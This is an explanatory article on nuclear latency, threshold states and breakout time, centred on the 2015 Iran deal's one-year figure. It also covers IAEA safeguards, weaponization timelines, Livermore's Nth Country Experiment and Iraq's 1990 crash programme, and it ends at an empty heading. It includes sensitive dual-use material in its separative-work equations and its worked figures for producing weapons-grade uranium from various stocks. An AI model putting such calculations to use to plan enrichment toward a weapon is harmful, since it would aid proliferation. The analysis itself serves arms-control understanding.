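# Nuclear latency, threshold states and breakout time as measures of how fast a follower could catch up

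## What a bomb requires, and what latency, threshold and breakout mean

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, judged by the facilities, material and skills it already has. Any country with a nuclear industry has some. A few have so much that getting a weapon depends more on a political decision than on new technology, and analysts call these threshold states. Breakout time measures one part of this capacity, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb. The measure became famous through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. Supporters praised the deal for stretching Iran's breakout time to about 12 months, and critics complained that a 12-month breakout time lasting a decade was too little. Members of Congress in particular judged the deal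 by that figure, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

### From uranium to a weapon

A nuclear explosive works by a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In practice, bombs use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which are together called fissile material. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make one of them, and this is arguably the hardest and most expensive step in building a bomb.

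The uranium route starts with mined uranium, which contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains the reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers usually turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through long chains of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones a little at a time. Most power reactors use fuel containing three to five percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent.

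Plutonium for a bomb is made in a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. A state with reactors but no reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium in a bomb. Iran was in that position before the 2015 deal, which is why arguments about Iranian breakout have nearly always been about centrifuges.

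Enrichment and reprocessing plants can both serve power stations as well as bombs. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if the operator reconfigures them and keeps enriching. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach the weapons-grade level of 90 percent. A reprocessing plant yields plutonium that a utility can blend with uranium into mixed-oxide fuel and burn for electricity. At either kind of plant, an outsider sees much the same equipment whether the owner wants fuel or weapons.

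The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly as much material as a state might need to make one nuclear explosive. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. (The Arms Control Association attributes a figure of 4 kg of plutonium to the agency, but the agency's own table lists 8 kg.) At 90 percent enrichment, nearly 28 kg of uranium metal contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The amounts allow for losses in manufacture, and states with experience have built warheads with less.

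Weaponization comes next. A centrifuge plant produces a gas, which the state must convert into metal, shape into a core, and fit into a package of explosives and electronics that sets off the chain reaction at the right instant. The state can work on the non-nuclear parts separately while the centrifuges are still running. The last step is delivery. A warhead for a ballistic missile has to be smaller and lighter than a device that only needs to explode on a test site.

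### The treaty and the inspectors

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) treats their exclusive position as central to the treaty. Every other party promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, it keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

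That right contains no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. The treaty also does not define what it means to manufacture a weapon. Levite and Dalton (2026) emphasize this gap in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their account, the negotiators understood that a state could come very close to a bomb while complying with the text. They write that many governments would renounce weapons only if they kept the option for an emergency, and that the vagueness helped get them to sign.

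Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere; the drafters of the NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to give reasons. A state that withdraws keeps its plants, its trained people and, in practice, its nuclear material.

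The three-month notice period for withdrawal is short, and it can shrink. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and claimed that it owed no further notice because the time it had served under an earlier notice counted, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records. A month later, the IAEA's board reported to the Security Council that the agency could not verify what was happening to North Korea's nuclear material. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause when they urged parliament to begin withdrawal "in the shortest possible time", according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*.

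The IAEA checks compliance with the treaty through safeguards, its system of accounting, inspection and monitoring. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. They have far better tools for the first two tasks than for the third. An additional protocol, which a state may accept or decline, gives them more information and access to more places. In 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, 137 of which also had a protocol. It concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 61 with a protocol, it reached that conclusion only for declared material.

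The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on estimates of how fast a state could turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. It estimates one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in compounds such as oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built the conversion plant, tested the process, and made and tested every non-nuclear part, and because they leave out final assembly.

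The IAEA does not routinely inspect nearly any of the steps in building a bomb that come after acquiring the nuclear material. Levite and Dalton point out that neither the agency nor any other international body has a standing mandate over warhead design, missiles or military preparations.

### The vocabulary, applied to an invented state

Suppose a country called Velland belongs to the NPT and runs one declared enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel. It has several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, capable physicists and metalworkers, and some missiles, but no reprocessing plant. Foreign analysts estimate that if the whole plant switched to making weapons-grade uranium, it would produce a first significant quantity in two months, and that building a device would take ten more. These figures are invented. The terms latency, threshold and breakout each apply to Velland in a different way.

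| Term | Meaning | What an analyst would write about Velland |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | Capacity to build weapons, given existing facilities, material and skills | A judgement: strong in uranium, absent in plutonium, unproven in weaponization |
| Breakout time | Time to a first significant quantity of weapons-grade material, without the weapon | A number: 2 months |
| Time to a weapon | Breakout time plus whatever more it takes to build a working device | A number, with wider error: 12 months |
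| Sneakout | Producing the material in undeclared facilities | A conditional number: 10 months in a hidden plant with a fifth of the capacity, if such a plant exists |
| Threshold state | A state that a decision, more than new technology, separates from a weapon | A judgement: arguable |
| Hedging | Deliberately keeping the option open without deciding to build | A judgement about motive: yes if ministers ordered a bigger plant than the reactors need in order to have the option, no if a utility overestimated demand |

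Breakout time and time to a weapon, the two numbers people most often confuse, can change independently. If Velland's engineers quietly spend a year making and testing the non-nuclear parts, time to a weapon falls from twelve months to about three. Breakout time is still two months, because nothing has changed at the centrifuges.

A longer route does not always give other governments more warning. If inspectors notice the misuse of the declared plant after two weeks, those governments have six weeks left before the material exists. The hidden plant takes ten months, but if an intelligence service finds it after nine months, they have only one month left. The measure that matters to them is the response window, the time in which they can detect a violation and act before it succeeds. Real cases may also mix the declared and hidden routes. In one path in the IAEA's glossary, a state secretly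 reprocesses declared spent fuel at a declared facility, then converts the product to metal at a hidden site.

### Where the threshold lies

"Threshold" is the loosest word in the table. Levite and Dalton open with four remarks about Iran, made between 2015 and 2025, that show how loose it is. Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, called Iran a threshold state in August 2015 because it had the capabilities and was "very close to getting there". Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, claimed in February 2024 that his country had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security", and compared its achievements to making a car's gearbox and engine separately. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, did not use the word, but said in March 2024 that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to such high levels. In May 2025, US Secretary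 of State Marco Rubio treated enrichment to 60 percent as enough to make a country "in essence" a threshold state.

Moniz, Salehi and Rubio used different tests. Moniz considered how close Iran was to a bomb overall, Salehi considered whether it had all the parts, and Rubio considered only how highly its uranium was enriched. When Moniz called Iran a threshold state in 2015, it had stopped enriching even to 20 percent under an interim agreement, so it would have failed a test that required 60 percent.

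Levite and Dalton define a threshold state more firmly, as one that already has the means to produce a first explosive device some three to six months after its leaders decide to build one. They group those means into five areas: fissile material, weaponization, delivery vehicles, the military organization to handle the weapons, and a strategy for holding the option and using it politically. A state that has already made the cores and the other components has passed the threshold, even if it keeps them in separate buildings, as India and Pakistan are thought to have done in the 1990s.

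A time limit of three to six months improves on the alternatives because it covers building the device as well as producing the material. Velland falls outside the limit when it needs twelve months and inside it after its quiet year, although its breakout time is the same in both cases. The definition is less clear about what must be ready by the end. The headline version requires one explosive device, but elsewhere the study refers to deliverable weapons, which could take considerably longer.

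They also make intention part of the definition. A threshold state must want to be one, at least tacitly, and must have a plan for going further. They reserve "latency" for capacity that builds up unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes. Hedging falls between the two, and Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2003) had already described it as a national strategy between pursuing weapons and giving them up. This scheme suits policymakers, who have to care about motive, but it is awkward for measurement, because two states with identical plants would get different labels if their leaders were believed to have different intentions. The broader sense of latency, capacity whatever the motive, lets an analyst measure capacity without having to guess at motives.

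### Capacity and intention

Breakout time measures a country's capacity, not its intent. The Arms Control Association notes that every country has a breakout time, including those that would first have to build a plant. The number can change without a change in intent. Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about 12 months in May 2019 to between three and six months in June 2020, the same month the US State Department reported that Iran was not engaged in the key activities of designing and developing a weapon. The IAEA likewise plans by mapping the paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether the state intends to take one.

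Even an estimate of capacity depends on who makes it. Levite and Dalton note that Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible. Foreign experts tend to reason from their own countries' programmes, whose practices may be decades old and more careful than a newcomer's.

The historical record gives no simple rule for turning estimates of how soon a state could build a bomb into forecasts of whether or when it will. Levite and Dalton judge that Japan, which has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s, could probably build weapons within months, but it has built none. India exploded a device in 1974 but waited more than a decade before it began to manufacture weapons. South Africa was preparing a test site in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and later secretly acquired a handful of bombs.

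## How breakout time is calculated for uranium enrichment

Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work needed to turn the uranium a state already holds into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. People who argued over the 2015 Iran deal accepted this standard physics formula but disagreed about which uranium and centrifuges to count, how well the centrifuges run, and how many more Iran could connect once a breakout began.

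### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams, an enriched product and the depleted leftovers, which engineers call tails. Write the masses of feed, product and tails as $F$, $P$ and $W$, and the fraction of uranium-235 in each as $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance:

$$F = P + W \qquad\qquad x_F F = x_P P + x_W W$$

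Solving for the feed gives

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

One significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the plant starts from natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, the ratio of feed to product is 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218, so the plant needs about 6,100 kg of natural uranium.

Mass alone does not measure the effort. For that, engineers give each stream a value that depends on its composition:

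$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

This function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU). Physicists chose this value function so that a given centrifuge does roughly the same amount of separative work per year whatever the enrichment of the gas inside it. An analyst can therefore rate a centrifuge with a single number and divide the required work by that number.

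Producing 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 218.2 kg of feed and leaves about 217.2 kg of tails at 0.3%. With $V(0.9)$ = 1.758, $V(0.003)$ = 5.771 and $V(0.00711)$ = 4.869, the work required is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or roughly 193 SWU. Producing 28 kg therefore requires about 5,400 SWU.

If the feed is uranium enriched to 60 percent and the tails are left at 20 percent, each kilogram of product needs 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of tails. The work is 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081, or about 2.24 SWU per kilogram. Producing 28 kg therefore takes 49 kg of feed and about 63 SWU, less than 1/80 of the work needed from natural uranium.

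### Why most of the work comes early

Some of that difference comes from the wasteful tails in the second example. Holding the tails at 0.3 percent throughout gives a fairer comparison.

| Starting material | Feed needed for 28 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the work already done | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,110 kg | 5,400 SWU | 0% | 140 |
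| 3.67% | 745 kg | 1,930 SWU | 64% | 26 |
| 20% | 127 kg | 520 SWU | 90% | 4 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 98% | 0.7 |

Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238, and the last column shows that most of it is removed early. Natural uranium has 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reaching 3.67 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, removes 114 of those 140. Going from there to 90 percent removes about 26. This takes many more passes through a centrifuge, because each pass improves the ratio of the isotopes by only a small factor, but by then there is far less gas to process.

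Simon Henderson's guide to breakout for the Washington Institute shows the same pattern with slightly richer tails, at 0.4 percent. Using a spreadsheet that the physicist Richard Garwin built, Henderson calculates that producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and 18 from uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. A state with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the enrichment work, which is why negotiators cared about Iran's stockpile as much as its centrifuges.

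### Rebuilding the one-year figure

The European External Action Service's *Annex I*, the nuclear annex to the deal, contains the limits that produced the one-year breakout time. For ten years, Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, at its Natanz plant, and would keep them in their existing cascades, the groups of machines that pass gas from one to the next. For 15 years, it would enrich no further than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) at that level, and keep no nuclear material at Fordow, its second enrichment site. Iran would store its surplus centrifuges at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring.

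An analyst calculates how much work a group of IR-1 centrifuges can do from the number of machines and the output of each. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen (2015), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, reports that the installed machines had each performed 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At those rates, 5,060 machines do between 3,800 and 5,060 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium alone, they would need 13 to 17 months to do 5,400 SWU.

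The permitted stockpile shortens that time. About two-thirds of the mass of uranium hexafluoride is uranium, so 300 kg of the gas contains roughly 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that much uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 950 SWU, work Iran would already have done. The remaining 4,450 SWU would take between 10.5 and 14 months, a range that includes one year.

More elaborate models give much the same answer. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, calculated breakout times with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia. For about 6,000 IR-1s and the same 300 kg, they got a mean of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 months (Albright 2015, *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*). The US government's method was classified, but Albright understood from officials that it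 was similar.

The same division shows how the one-year breakout time would have shrunk under Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment after year ten. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduces the plan, which the Associated Press obtained, section by section. By the end of year 13, Iran would have 2,500 to 3,500 advanced centrifuges, doing about 12,500 SWU a year. Dividing 4,450 by 12,500 gives a little over four months, close to the Institute's estimate of four. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall capacity the same, which is hard to reconcile with the plan.

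### Why the estimates differ

Experts who agreed on the number of centrifuges still disagreed about their output. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, expected about 5,000 IR-1s to make 100 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a month, or 1,200 kg a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center expected 1,400 to 2,000 kg a year from 5,060. Assuming 0.3 percent tails, Albright's figure implies roughly 0.7 SWU per machine a year and the Center's about 0.8 to 1.2. This difference alone can change a breakout estimate by several months.

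Breakout estimates also depend on whether past output is a fair guide to what centrifuges can produce. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, puts the observed performance of the IR-1 centrifuge several times below its theoretical capacity, which suggests room for improvement. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the talks, addressed this possibility in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He argued that eight years of operation should show roughly what the machines could do, because Iran had wanted to build up a large stock of enriched uranium as a fait accompli and so had little reason to hold them back.

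An operator in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which reduces the separative work but uses more feed. Enriching from 3.67 to 90 percent with 0.4 percent tails takes 63 SWU and about 27 kg of feed per kilogram of product. With 1.5 percent tails, it takes only 40 SWU but about 41 kg of feed. At that rate one bomb would need over 1,100 kg of feed. A state with tonnes of reactor-grade uranium has enough feed for this, but the 203 kg stockpile cap rules it out, as well as removing the head start that a larger stockpile would give.

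The Natanz cascades were arranged to make reactor fuel, and engineers would have to reconfigure them to enrich that product to 90 percent. *Coming Up Short*, a post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, estimates the delay with a deliberately crude model. In the model, Iran starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, adds two IR-1 cascades a month, and has 1,000 kg of that material by the end of month seven. The final enrichment takes just under two more months, for a total of about nine if engineers could reconfigure the plant instantly. The actual reconfiguration time would bring the total closer to a year. The post treats the 300 kg as pure uranium and stops at 25 kg of product instead of 28, and correcting both adds about two months.

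Even a small amount of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent can shorten breakout time considerably. In 2015 Iran had about 230 kg of it, as oxide, scrap and reactor fuel. Albright calculated that recovering just 34 kg would cut the mean breakout time to 10 or 11 months, because, by the formula, enriching those 34 kg had taken more work than enriching the entire 203 kg of 3.67 percent uranium Iran could keep. US officials left the near-20-percent material out of their calculation once Iran had mixed it with aluminium for fuel. Albright thought this too generous, because Iraq had been preparing in 1990 and 1991 to recover uranium from reactor fuel within months. The final text required Iran to make the oxide into fuel plates, export it or dilute it, which removed most of this risk.

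Critics of the one-year figure argued that Iran might need less than a significant quantity for a bomb. If it needed a quarter less, breakout under the caps would fall from ten and a half months to about seven and a half at 1 SWU per machine. The time falls by more than a quarter because the stockpile would cover a larger share of the work. Nephew replied that Iran would be risking everything on its first bomb and would want a margin of safety. This is plausible, but it assumes Iran would be cautious, which no calculation can check.

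Some breakout estimates differ only because their inputs differ. In March 2015, Heinonen published an estimate of nine months, shorter than the promised year, because he relied on press reports that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges. His method assumes that a bomb requires 5,000 SWU and that each centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year. For the 5,060 centrifuges that negotiators settled on, it gives almost exactly 12 months.

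### The stored IR-2m centrifuges

The most serious technical dispute was over roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model that Iran had installed at Natanz but had not used there. Each could do an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, so together they could nearly double the capacity of the permitted plant. The deal required Iran to remove them but let it keep them in a hall at the same site.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the 12-month figure assumed that Iran would not reinstall its stored centrifuges during a breakout. The Institute thought it likely that Iran would reinstall them, which would shorten breakout to seven months. Albright had told the Senate that it would take six to seven months. His estimates are easy to check with the division used above, assuming 170 centrifuges per cascade, 4 SWU for each IR-2m and 0.75 to 1 SWU for each IR-1.

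| What Iran reinstalls after it starts | Albright's estimate | Simple division |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 to 14 months | 10½ to 14 months |
| IR-1s, two cascades a month | 9 to 10 months | 8½ to 10½ months |
| IR-2ms first, then IR-1s, two cascades a month | 6 to 7 months | 6½ to 7½ months |

The arithmetic is sound if Iran could reinstall the machines at that pace and make them work. Energy Secretary Moniz testified that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything it had dismantled. Nephew argued that Iran could hardly reinstall 13,000 centrifuges during a one-year breakout, since it had installed about 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next. He added that machines tend to break when engineers rush.

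These replies are good answers to anyone who assumed that Iran would reinstall all its stored centrifuges at once. They are much weaker against Albright's argument, because the IR-2ms made up only about six cascades. He pointed out that Moniz's estimate of two to three years implied an average of two to three cascades a month, and Nephew's figures imply about the same. At that rate, Iran could reinstall all the IR-2ms within three months.

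The better argument for the government's position was that Iran might not trust its IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had run one IR-2m cascade at a pilot plant for several years, but had not run any of the six in the main hall. Albright acknowledged the risk but judged that Iran would take it to move faster. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, later disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites his judgement that Iran would probably have used less efficient machines if it had not since gained experience with advanced ones.

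On balance, the official assumption was defensible in 2015 but fragile, because it depended on Iran's inexperience and the caps could not undo any experience Iran gained. The dispute returned when negotiators tried to revive the deal. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could again store its advanced centrifuges, and by then State Department officials also expected less than a year.

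### Why a year

The 12-month figure came from the reasoning that breakout should take longer than detecting it and responding to it combined, not from a formula. Heinonen gave rough figures for detection. If Iran did not try to hide its activity, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to conceal it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples (swabs that pick up traces of uranium), which take at least two months to analyze. A second round of samples and questions would take at least another month.

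Heinonen thought this delay would leave only three or four months to act, which fits the breakout time of seven or eight months he expected from the reported deal. With a full year of breakout time, the same delay would leave eight or nine months.

The time governments need depends on how they plan to respond. Bombing an enrichment plant takes weeks at most. Sanctions and negotiations take far longer, and supporters of the one-year target wanted time for them. At a hearing reported by The Tower, Senator Robert Menendez said that six or seven months would be too short for sanctions to work, so a future president would have to accept a nuclear-armed Iran or attack it. By that standard, even a year looks tight. Albright noted that the ten-year limit on Iran's centrifuges had taken 12 years to negotiate.

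The number also had a political purpose. Gary Samore, who had coordinated policy on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama White House, said officials needed a one-year figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". A Foreign Policy Research Institute essay from early 2015, before the deal was final, quoted him and listed seven objections to the one-year figure.

### The objections and the replies

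The essay first objected that a single bomb's worth of uranium is a meaningless endpoint, because Iran would need one device to test and at least one more to deter anybody. A real breakout would therefore take longer than the official estimate. The Arms Control Association and Nephew, who both defended the deal, agreed that a dash for one bomb made little sense. But this objection favors the deal, because under its caps Iran would use up its stockpile on the first bomb and need another 13 months or more for a second. The objection works better against the claim that Iran was two months from a bomb before the deal, which had made almost any agreement look good.

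Two more objections concerned centrifuges that Iran might bring into use. The Institute's analysts could not think of a way to disable stored machines that would take more than six months to reverse, and North Korea had undone similar measures faster than expected. Critics such as the political scientist Alan Kuperman wanted the surplus centrifuges destroyed. Nephew answered that Iran would then demand factories to make spare parts for its IR-1s, and that legitimate production would help hide illegitimate production. This is a strong argument for keeping old IR-1s, which the deal allowed Iran to use as replacements, but it does not explain why Iran needed to keep its IR-2ms.

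The essay also warned that Iran might have centrifuges nobody had counted, which a breakout estimate based on declared machines would leave out. Inspectors could count the rotor tubes and bellows that Iran declared, but Albright complained that the deal gave them too little information about past purchases to tell whether the declaration was complete.

The fourth objection was that a stockpile cap works only if Iran keeps getting rid of uranium. Iran could claim a breakdown or a shipping delay, let the stock grow, and start its breakout with more uranium. At Albright's production rate of 100 kg a month, each month of delay would shorten a later breakout by about a month. Inspectors with daily access to Natanz would see the stock growing, so the difficulty would be getting governments to respond to a modest overrun. Albright therefore proposed a series of smaller penalties, rising from slowing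 nuclear exports to restoring sanctions.

Much of the next two objections no longer applied to the final text. The essay objected to a proposal to limit Iran's output by restricting the gas it fed into its centrifuges, but the negotiators limited the centrifuges instead. The essay also argued that Iran would never attempt a breakout at Natanz, which aircraft could destroy, and would use the deeply buried Fordow site. The deal left 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, with no uranium, and they would need about five years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. Iran could still try to move more centrifuges in. The essay argued that a war over the movement of equipment was unlikely, and the replies did not really settle that point.

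The essay's last objection was that extra time might not help, because a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to be talked out of it. The essay also argued that Iran might be better deterred by expecting an immediate attack than by expecting months of diplomacy, though it conceded that more time was better, all else being equal. Supporters of the target could reply that a longer window leaves the military option open while adding others. Counting centrifuges cannot show whether those other options would work during a breakout, because that depends on how Iran's leaders would behave.

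## From weapons-grade material to a usable weapon

Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, still in the form of a gas. When negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for all the other work on a first nuclear explosive, according to the Congressional Research Service. They assumed that Iran would do this work while enriching the uranium, during the year of breakout time, so they put the total time to a weapon at about one year.

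### Work that can start early

Only making the metal core and the final assembly have to wait for the weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association describes making the core as turning the gas into powder and the powder into metal. Engineers can design, make and test the explosives and electronics years earlier, and metalworkers can practise on a substitute material.

The steps that have to wait for the uranium can be quick. The IAEA estimates that they take one to three weeks starting from uranium compounds, or seven to ten days starting from uranium metal, assuming everything else is ready. In *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) similarly thought that Iraq could finish a weapon within a few weeks of receiving the uranium if it had already made the other parts.

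Outsiders may not know whether a state has made those preparations. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) point out in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that Iran could make the other components on a laboratory scale, which would be hard to detect.

### The same breakout time with and without preparation

Velland, the invented state, cut its time to a weapon from twelve months to three without changing its breakout time. Four stages account for both totals: enriching the uranium ($E$), making the metal core ($M$), making and testing the non-nuclear parts ($N$), and assembling the device ($A$). If the work on the parts begins on the same day as enrichment, the time to a weapon is

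$$T = \max(E + M,\; N) + A$$

The longer of the two parallel jobs sets the pace, and assembly follows.

| Stage | Velland unprepared | Velland after its quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, $E$ | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Metal core, $M$ | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Non-nuclear parts still to make, $N$ | 51 weeks | 0 |
| Assembly, $A$ | 1 week | 1 week |
| All stages added together | 64 weeks | 13 weeks |
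| Time to a weapon, $T$ | 52 weeks | 13 weeks |

Suppose Velland accepts a treaty that lengthens its enrichment time from 9 weeks to 26. If it is unprepared, its time to a weapon stays at 52 weeks, because the uranium is still ready long before the parts. If it is prepared, its time to a weapon rises from 13 weeks to 30.

On the official estimates, the same arithmetic implies that the Iran deal barely delayed the earliest date at which Iran could have had a bomb. Before the interim agreement of 2013, Iran's breakout time was two or three months. US intelligence agencies believed that the rest of the work, starting from where they thought Iran stood, would take a year. If so, Iran was already about a year from a weapon, and raising breakout time to a year added only the few weeks needed to make the core and assemble the device.

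The deal would have made a large difference if Iran was better prepared than the agencies thought. A state cannot finish a bomb before it has the material, however much secret work it has done on the other parts. Breakout time is therefore the minimum time to a weapon, provided the state has no other source of material.

### Designing a bomb from open sources

Part of the work on the non-nuclear parts is designing them. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a country without access to secrets could produce a credible design. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has assembled what survives of the record of this Nth Country Experiment. ("Nth country" was the term of the time for whichever state might get the bomb next.)

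The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use only unclassified literature and unclassified technical help, including computer time. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint. The laboratory expected the project to last a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work.

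They believed their design was credible without a test. According to Dobson, the Livermore weapons designer James Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

The physicists acknowledged that they could have finished a simpler uranium design in much less than three years, but they chose plutonium partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. On the other hand, Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Outsiders also have to take the laboratory's verdict largely on trust, because government reviewers removed most of the technical content before releasing the reports.

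The experiment is good evidence that design need not delay a state with a few able physicists, who can do the work years ahead without a plant that satellites could photograph. It is much weaker evidence about how long it takes to build a whole weapon, because nobody built anything. The participants assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants and workshops. They estimated that making the plutonium would require a $60 million complex costing about $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people. Frank also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, since weapon designers learn a good deal from practice and from one another.

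### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991, using uranium it would enrich itself. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still far from producing any. In the middle of that month, according to Albright, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, enrich some of it further, and build a weapon within six months. When officials disclosed the plan five years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995) gave a slightly later target of April 1991.

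Allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991. After five months, Iraq was only ready to begin recovering the uranium from the fuel, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which cites a later IAEA report. The IAEA's planning figures allow one to three months to turn highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel into finished metal parts. Iraq had spent longer than that on preparations the IAEA assumes are already complete.

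Albright, who took part in the inspections, reports that the inspectors concluded Iraq could have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had overcome certain technical problems. That would have been roughly ten to sixteen months after the order, while Iraq had planned on six. When the order came, Iraq already had a weapon team and a design in progress.

A missile warhead would have taken Iraq longer than a first weapon. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records that the 1988 design was far too heavy for Iraq's missiles and that the weapon team had orders to make it lighter. Iraq was developing a larger missile from a satellite launcher, but did not expect to complete it until 1993, two years after the planned date of the first weapon. As a fallback, it could have put a warhead on an almost unmodified Al Hussein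 missile and accepted a range of only 300 km. The IAEA thought Iraq had probably also begun developing a modified Al Hussein in August or September 1990 as part of the crash programme, although Iraqi officials dismissed that option as impracticable.

Some of this delay was due to difficulties particular to Iraq, and the inspectors' dates are estimates because bombing stopped the work before it was finished. But the case is strong evidence against treating the IAEA's conversion times, or a government's own schedule, as a forecast.

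### Iran's AMAD project

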